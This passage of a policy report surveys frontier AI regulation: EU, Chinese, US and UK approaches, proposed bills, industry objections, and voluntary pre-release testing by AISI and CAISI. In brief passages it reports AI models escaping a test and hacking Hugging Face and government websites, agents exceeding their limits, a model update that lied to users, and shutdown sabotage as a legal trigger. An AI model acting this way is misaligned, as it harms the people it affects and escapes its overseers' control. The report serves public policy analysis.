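Still, no official has to approve Larch before its release. The AI Office may receive the full report on the day the public gets access, or three weeks later, and an evaluation takes time after that. The office can ask questions once it knows the model exists, but its power to withdraw a model will mostly matter after release. Withdrawing a model that customers use online may still prevent further harm. If Larch were open-weight, thousands of people could have copies before the Commission acted, and a withdrawal order wouldn't remove those copies.

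### China's check before launch

China requires providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before the public gets access. The requirement is part of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The provider tests the service itself or hires an assessor, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before the national office completes the filing.

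A national standard lists 31 risks that providers should test for and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also requires a separate set of prompts that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. To prevent a service from passing by refusing everything, the standard also includes harmless prompts, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of those.

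By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, so China has shown that a government can run compulsory checks on many products before launch. This is weaker evidence that officials can judge catastrophic risk. The first group of risks in the standard concerns content that violates "core socialist values", and checking whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer is much easier than checking whether it could help an expert team build a weapon. The rules also exempt companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a dangerous model could run inside a company for months without a filing.

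### Who could stop a model in the United States

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of several competing proposals in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. It would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report much like the one California requires, and it would add outside checks depending on the developer's size.

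A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If Larch's developer had $1 billion in annual revenue, it would need the auditor but not the verifier.

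Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier values Larch's benefits at $20 billion and estimates that the worst plausible incident would cost $1 trillion. Larch passes if the chance of that incident is one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 20, which makes it $50 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

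The verifier reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

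The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

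The Secretary could issue an emergency order only for a risk that is present or impending. If the verifier found Larch's safeguards inadequate but no catastrophe near, it could recommend corrections and the developer would have to respond, but the Secretary couldn't use the emergency power. Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The revisions would also preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, whereas the bill as introduced would override state rules on frontier risk. Trahan hadn't published the revised text by late November.

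Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. It would cover developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and undergo regular reviews by registered evaluators. They could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

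Anthropic's proposed bill would give the government a narrower power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The government might therefore be unable to stop a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

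In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving government the authority to block training or releases. He said only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Such a rule would address internal use, which a check tied to public release can miss.

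The other bills differ in when the government could act. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers including ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behavior, and a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

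The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to requiring approval before release. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

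Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would prohibit the release of any model whose developer didn't take part. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model after tests produced alarming results. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

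| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence | At what level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | A written finding, which may follow a verifier's referral; a preliminary determination is enough for a 45-day order | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage |
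| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The department's case, which may draw on registered evaluators' findings | A similar level, but only from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that an incident has occurred | Ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or specified signs of lost control |
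| American AI Security Act | The government, through the NSA's review | Access to the model and the developer's test results | Capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy, if the developer doesn't take part | The developer's failure to cooperate | None |

None of these proposals is law. Any bill, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. By mid-September, a group including Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had announced a revived AI safety bill but hadn't formally introduced it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

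Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, four more than Democrats have, and President Trump, who favors self-policing by the industry, could veto what passes. Any federal power to stop a model's release will therefore probably need Republican support.

### Would approval be slow, political and unreliable?

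Opponents of a power to stop release expect it to delay useful products. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) compares such a power with the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. Delay matters in AI because a model can lose much of its commercial value once a rival releases a better one.

Legislators can limit this delay with a deadline. If Larch's developer gave the NSA access on 21 May, the American AI Security Act's first 30 days would end on 20 June, in time for the planned release. With the extension, Larch might have to wait until 20 July. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without an answer. This protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but an understaffed agency might let the models that are hardest to assess be released without a decision.

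A 60-day review would still be longer than the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial. It would hurt a developer's competitive position less if every American rival faced the same wait, but a foreign company could gain ground. Because of these drawbacks, a government has good reason to limit reviews to a few of the most capable models.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks large companies would welcome this burden because smaller ones couldn't afford it. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring verifiers only for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Its emergency orders would apply to any developer of a frontier model, so a small company would avoid most of the routine costs but could still be stopped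 from releasing something catastrophic.

The political objection is stronger. An official who can block a model could use that power to punish a company for criticizing the government or to help a competitor. China's standard shows how a safety check can also control political speech. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason that a shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency.

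A narrow law can reduce this danger, which exists even without a law. The federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to Reuters, although Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who ordered a restriction on a model would have to give written reasons based on a short list of harms, and the order would expire. The act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a judge, which protects companies better but could delay action if a model were already spreading through other people's networks.

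Immature tests are the hardest problem. Suppose one frontier model in 20 is too dangerous to release, and a test catches nine in ten dangerous models but wrongly fails one in ten safe ones. Out of 200 models, ten are dangerous and 190 are safe. The test stops nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its stops are mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from 19 unnecessary delays compares with the harm from nine dangerous releases. The delays may be acceptable if each stop lasts a few weeks while evaluators look more closely, but companies would have a strong case against permanent stops.

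A developer that makes the release decision itself relies on the same immature science as a government would, and it has a commercial reason to give itself the benefit of the doubt. But a government's approval could create false confidence. Thierer warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and stop competing to exceed it. Testing can also miss a harm that nobody looked for. Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models hadn't prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. Dodds was arguing for stronger rules, but a power to stop release would have helped only if someone had tested for that behavior and had access to the right version of the model.

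The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid a fixed test that companies could learn to pass. Each verifier proposes its own methods and explains how it will update them, and it loses its license if they become obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this approach uses specialists' expertise and competition among them, while the government sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only when danger is imminent.

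However, the developer chooses its verifier, so verifiers may compete for business by being lenient. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules, and a verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, which removes one reason to be careful. A government that adopted this system would need to repeat some of the verifiers' work to find out whether they were too lenient.

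These difficulties favor a power that is temporary, open to challenge in court, and limited to a few severe harms. They count against a general licensing system in which every model needs permission before release. But with open-weight models, a government has to use even a narrow power before release, so it can't rely on emergency orders alone if it fears irreversible harm.

### Calls for a ban

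Some people think that no report or test could make the most powerful systems safe enough to build. The sponsors of the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill want a ban, as do Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who announced plans in September for a permanent American ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. They argue that if a system could outwit the people testing it, passing a test would prove little, and a regulator might have no second chance after a mistake. The Sanders–Casar proposal would cover systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans by other means, WLRN reports. With a ban, officials would not have to decide how much risk from superintelligence is acceptable. But they would still have to recognize a prohibited system before anyone finished building it, which would require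 tests during training and access to the company's work. Recognizing one could be difficult because models already exceed human performance in some fields and fall short in others.

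## The case for no new law, or for none yet

Governments that decline to legislate do so for different reasons. British ministers say the country may eventually need a law on frontier AI, but that governments should agree on common principles first. The Trump administration rejects mandatory rules altogether, and some executives and trade associations have made arguments that would count against almost any law. Delaying a law makes sense only if waiting does little harm and governments are likely to agree on those principles, while rejecting one altogether depends on companies being careful enough without a legal duty.

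### Britain's promise and its postponement

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*). Labour won, but more than a year later it had introduced no bill. The LabourList article attributes the delay to "competing priorities" and says more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties want the government to keep its promise. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, hasn't introduced a bill either. Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has no government backing and is unlikely to progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

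By July 2026, ministers had a better reason for delaying a law than a crowded timetable. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to get access to models before release. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he credits this access to the expertise AISI had built up by working with the companies, and asks why Britain should replace a method that works. He didn't rule out a later statute. But he made the comparison before the European Commission gained its power to demand access to models on 2 August.

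In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites abroad, the government became less confident in the existing rules. A spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI supported binding British requirements for the few companies at the frontier. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at Labour's conference that month, Narayan said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese's *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026).

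Burnham set out the current policy on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which AISI said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which would include openness about risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, and that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

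This policy is hard to reconcile with the warning that came with it. Burnham said that waiting until the G20 summit in November 2027 to respond would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The government says that any new measures will depend on evidence, but AISI warns in its letter that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement may appear only once the process has begun. Ministers haven't said what evidence would persuade them to legislate, so nobody outside government can tell whether the conditions for a law are closer to being met.

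### Jonathan Reynolds's argument

Reynolds, the Business Secretary, defended the policy on 6 December. The day before, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. The BBC asked Reynolds whether the law could force them to. Nation.Cymru reports his answer, which has several steps.

Companies in the United States develop frontier models and Chinese companies follow after a delay, so no other single country can control the technology by passing a law. If Britain imposed a legal duty, developers might withhold their models. Reynolds said that losing access would be "counterproductive" in a contest between two great powers. In September, he had said that Britain needs access to models from abroad "to make sure we're protected" and regulating in the right way, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access'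 to US and Chinese AI models*. He thought a country with rules but "no one to regulate" would be as badly off as a country with all the companies and no rules. Britain should instead prepare for the risks, work with partners and build up its own AI companies.

Reynolds applied the same reasoning to a worldwide pause in development. According to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*, he said American companies "would have to be part of it". He didn't rule out a pause one day, but he considered Burnham's plan more deliverable.

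Reynolds is right about where the companies are, but a reporting duty would be meant only to tell British officials what a model can do before people in Britain start using it, not to control the technology. If Larch's developer reported that the model was unusually good at breaking into hospital computer systems, the health service could start repairing them before 21 June, which is the kind of preparation Reynolds wants. He is also right that a law won't make the risks go away, but that is true of almost any safety law, and it doesn't show that officials are better off without the information.

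A national law can also apply to models sold in the country, wherever the developer trained them, as the EU's and South Korea's laws do. The British government seems to accept that national law can reach foreign developers. In October it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, including broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

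The argument therefore rests mainly on the prediction that companies would withhold their models. One way to check this is to look at what developers did when other governments imposed duties on them. Whether companies would withhold models probably depends on what the law requires. Reynolds was responding to a question about compulsory testing, which would require a company to open an unreleased model to outsiders. Sending British officials a copy of a report already written for California or the EU would burden a company far less, so it would have less reason to give up British customers.

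"Access" can mean British hospitals, banks and software companies using frontier models, or AISI testing them before release. A developer that objected to a new law could keep selling to British customers while refusing to cooperate with AISI. Narayan's argument from July is about AISI's access, which he called "very tenuous". AISI losing access is more plausible than the whole British market losing it, because a developer can refuse AISI without losing sales.

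But Britain can lose that access without passing a law. In September, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Even when AISI gets access, it may not get enough. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan in July that AISI could not verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that a short testing window had produced only interim results for two of Anthropic's models. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. He had also said that the outcome mattered more than the method. By that standard, Anthropic's decision counts against the voluntary method, though one refusal doesn't show that a law would have worked better.

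### Regulating AI where people use it

Narayan made another argument to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, and it would apply even if every frontier developer were British (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to the internet than to a medicine, and that governments regulate it best when they can name a particular harm. Data protection and equality laws already apply to a decision whether a company makes it with AI or with simpler statistics. Existing regulators mostly check compliance after release, and AISI studies the largest models beforehand.

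He wants to fill specific gaps where he sees them. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, for example, so the government asked Parliament for powers to bring them under it. In a September answer, a minister confirmed that the policy is still to regulate most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Relying on existing regulators works well when a regulated organization stands between the model and the person it might harm. If a bank uses Larch to decide who gets a loan, the financial and equality regulators know the bank and can examine its decisions and punish it. They probably understand lending better than a new AI regulator would. But if someone at home asks Larch for help in making a pathogen, the user is a criminal who won't follow any regulator's guidance. The developer is then the only company that could prevent the harm.

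Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system whose design posed serious risks. He named the legal conditions for automated decision-making and said that many other regimes assess compliance afterward. The committee later objected that the law doesn't target the companies that create AI systems.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models behind the cyberattacks of summer 2026 were still in research and testing, so there was no customer use to regulate. A reporting duty tied only to release would have missed these incidents too. Narayan's approach assumes that most serious harm comes from the way customers use released models. Governments could check this assumption by counting how many serious incidents involve released models and how many happen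 inside the companies, but they would need the companies' records.

Narayan has also claimed that Britain doesn't need a new law on superintelligence because developing it there is already impossible. He said in September that the country lacks the data centers and the energy, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their material without a license, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. Ministers therefore can't rely on copyright law to learn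 about the dangers of Larch, which its developer trained in America.

### Does an international agreement have to come first?

A government has good reasons to want an international agreement before it passes a law. A developer that sells in 30 countries would rather write one report than 30, and a shared standard would make it harder for developers to play one government off against another. If Britain legislated in 2027 and the G20 then agreed on a different standard, Parliament would have to amend a new law, and companies would have to change systems they had just built.

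The Commons committee thinks Britain can do both, and its proposed plan combines a domestic bill with an international convention, as the Society for Computers & Law explains. Burnham's principles don't prevent a country from acting on them early. Parliament could pass a short law that requires developers to report risks and lets ministers set the format by regulation, so that ministers could later match it to an international standard. British officials would also go into the negotiations knowing which questions had produced useful answers.

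This reply is convincing for a law that only requires reports, because a mistake in a reporting form is easy to correct. It is less convincing for a law that lets the government stop releases. Developers might oppose that power strongly, and a public dispute with American companies could make an agreement with the American government less likely. Ministers who accept this argument could still pass the reporting duty now and leave the power to stop releases for later.

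The longer an agreement takes, the longer the country goes without compulsory reports. If the G20 settles the compact in November 2027, the government introduces a bill the following spring, and Parliament takes a year to pass it, developers would send their first compulsory reports in 2029, about two years after Larch's release. The agreement may also never come. Associated Press (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, yet Reynolds acknowledges that American companies would have to take part in a global pause. If the United States stays out, a government that waits for an agreement could end up never passing a law, without having decided against one.

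### The Trump administration's position

In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. Fladgate reports that he also called safety warnings a "hoax" at the UN General Assembly. His argument is mostly that China will catch up if rules slow American companies and Chinese companies ignore them. He has made winning the AI race a top economic and security priority, and he has said that only China is happy about what he calls a conspiracy against AI and data centers.

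This is a serious concern because China's best models are only months behind America's, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. But the argument depends on the rule causing a meaningful delay. A 60-day government review plainly could, while a report that a company writes from tests it is already running might take only some staff time. California has required such reports since January 2026. Researchers could compare the time between the end of training and release before and after that date, although they would have to allow for everything else that changed.

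The administration relies on voluntary testing arrangements that followed an executive order in June, as Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* explains, but it has also intervened abruptly. Anthropic suspended its models in June after the administration imposed export controls on Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's protections. The government also appeared to make OpenAI limit access to another model. Mint, which considers a permanent block on such models unworkable, complains that officials seemed to make up the rules as they went.

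So the administration objects to standing rules more than to government control. Having no standing rules may suit a president who wants to act quickly, but a developer can't plan for an order that has no published criteria, and might prefer a fixed duty to report. Other governments would also struggle to copy this approach. The US can use export controls against companies on its own territory, while Britain or Australia would have to ask a foreign company for help or find a legal power that applies to it. The June order is also a problem for Reynolds's argument, because it targeted foreigners first even though no British law had provoked it.

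Some people close to the administration want more oversight of AI than it offers. Dean Ball helped draft its AI Action Plan while he worked in the White House. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he opposes having the US government license AI models the way it licenses medicines, because the risks are too varied for one agency and licensing would concentrate too much power. But he thinks leaving the industry alone is unlikely to work, and he wants private organizations to do much of the checking. His objections to licensing don't apply to a law that requires reports and leaves the release decision to the company.

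### Burden, vague duties and missing standards

American trade associations fought California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law. Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called SB 53 "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards", and said its disclosure duties were vague. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wrote to Governor Hochul urging her to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it would harm innovation and competitiveness without making the public much safer. The letter was about the original bill, which would have banned some releases, so it is weaker evidence against the disclosure law that Hochul eventually approved.

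A law can be prescriptive and still vague. SB 53 specifies which documents developers must produce and by when, but not what counts as a sufficient account of catastrophic risk, so a company could spend a lot on lawyers without telling the public more than it does now.

The companies have the figures on the size of the burden, and they could publish how many hours their staff spend on the California documents beyond what they already spent on system cards. Until they do, a legislator has little way of telling a heavy burden from a routine complaint. The objection that the law lacks measurable standards is true of SB 53, but it supports a stricter law at least as well as it supports no law. Someone who thinks the duties are too loose to improve safety could ask for compulsory tests with published thresholds, which the industry would probably find more burdensome. The objection counts against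 any law only if nobody can yet write a good standard. Supporters of disclosure agree that nobody can, and they give that as their reason for starting with reports.

Governor Newsom had made related objections when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that the bill would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems. He also warned that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous", and he worried about innovation. A legislature could meet the first objection, which concerns the bill's design, by limiting duties to severe risks, as SB 53 largely does.

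Newsom's second reason is harder to answer, because SB 53 also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. A small model with dangerous skills would fall outside both the law he signed and the bill he vetoed. Evaluators can check how often this happens by giving small and large models the same tests for dangerous capabilities. If small models regularly matched large ones, a law based on computing power would cover the wrong companies. That would be a reason to change the threshold, though. Newsom has since moved toward more oversight. In September 2026 he ordered a group of experts to recommend ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws, and he accused the federal government of an "abject failure" to create meaningful oversight.

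### Rules that keep rivals out

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, shares David Sacks's suspicion that the leading companies would benefit from regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and that people could see this as "moat digging", meaning building a barrier to keep competitors out.

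A reporting law with no exemption for small companies would favor large ones, because a report takes much the same work whoever writes it. If complying cost every company $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. The start-up might sell itself to the larger company or never train a frontier model.

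The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare the start-up most of this cost. In this example, a company just over the $500 million threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to keep it out of a business where computing costs far more.

Large companies also disagree about these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding rules, but NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, campaigned against RAISE. If disclosure laws clearly helped large developers, more of them would presumably want one. The worry about helping large developers is more serious for Amodei's exemption, which would let competitors agree on how fast to develop their products, and for compulsory audits that only rich companies could afford. After a law takes effect, competition authorities could check whether fewer new companies train frontier models, and whether those that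 do stay just below the threshold.

### Do companies already have enough reason to be careful?

When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace and don't need coordinated intervention. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed new rules, but said developers who can't contain their experiments should shut down.

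Zuckerberg's claim is plausible up to a point. A company whose model causes a disaster could lose customers, face lawsuits and see its best researchers leave. About two weeks after the exchange, OpenAI provided what looks like an example. On 28 September it confirmed that it had decided, without an order from a regulator, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had launched earlier that month, because internal tests had shown that the update was adept at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had been trying to make the model persist in finishing tasks without taking unauthorized actions.

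OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over safety, but OpenAI gave up fairly little. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, so the company lost only an improvement. A company with no recent model to sell, whose rival had just released a better one, would have much more to lose. The fault was also one that customers would notice. People don't want to pay for a model that lies to them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel as well as a public one. If a model served every paying customer well but occasionally helped a stranger make a weapon, the company's commercial interests would conflict with the public's, and the GPT-6.1 case is weak evidence of what a company would do then.

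California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, had also been in force for nearly nine months when OpenAI cancelled the release. OpenAI may have cancelled it for reasons unrelated to the law, but the case can't show what companies do when they have no legal duty. OpenAI was under heavy political pressure too. Australia's prime minister had disclosed the break-in at the health portal five days earlier, and the White House met with AI executives the day after the cancellation.

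The same company's conduct that summer suggests the opposite. Its agents broke into two governments' websites, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had exceeded acceptable limits. Those companies had every incentive that Zuckerberg describes. They may have wanted to be careful and failed. If so, stronger incentives alone wouldn't have helped, but outside experts might have noticed what the staff missed.

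A fair test of Zuckerberg's claim would look at every model that a company's own staff considered risky and what the company then did about it. Cancellations alone are not enough evidence, because companies announce some of them, while the public rarely hears about cases in which executives overruled a worried safety team. Only the developers have records of all these cases, and without a law they can choose which ones to show.

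## What a government can do without passing a law

A government without a reporting law can ask developers for evidence about their models. It can offer help, contracts or electricity in return, and it can embarrass companies that refuse. It may also have powers under laws passed for other purposes. All of this can start sooner than a new statute, but most of it works only on a developer that wants something from the government.

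### Testing by agreement

Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets government scientists test a model before the public can use it. The practice grew out of the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI had agreed to "deepen access" to their models, the Star Tribune reported. The summit did not aim to set binding rules.

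The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons why officials wanted to run tests themselves. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and some tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. For example, a government laboratory can check a model's answers about nerve agents against classified files that companies can't use. Developers also have a reason to take part in such tests, because they may learn about a danger that their own staff couldn't have recognized.

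Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look for ways around a model's safeguards and tell the company what they find. The work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers secure their systems, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. By April 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 models. Narayan said in an answer published by UK Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment, but didn't say how many models had changed or what the companies had fixed.

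AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers use these versions to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, because testing the finished product only shows how hard the safeguards are to break. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

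This access is valuable, but it doesn't replace a risk report. If CAISI tested Larch in May, its scientists might find that the model could help someone make a pathogen. But they might not learn that the developer's staff had raised the same concern in March, or why managers had decided to go ahead.

The public may learn even less. NIST announced that, under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to send its suggestions to the developers, in collaboration with its British partner. Neither that announcement nor the one in May included a commitment to publish a report on each model, and CAISI can't publish the results of classified tests. Britain and the United States could require publication in future agreements, but a developer might then offer less access.

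President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second American route. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The order rules out using this framework to create compulsory licensing (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

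Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A day earlier, advocates had written to the president asking for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the terms of a voluntary agreement are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to them, so breaking them is less likely to damage the company's reputation.

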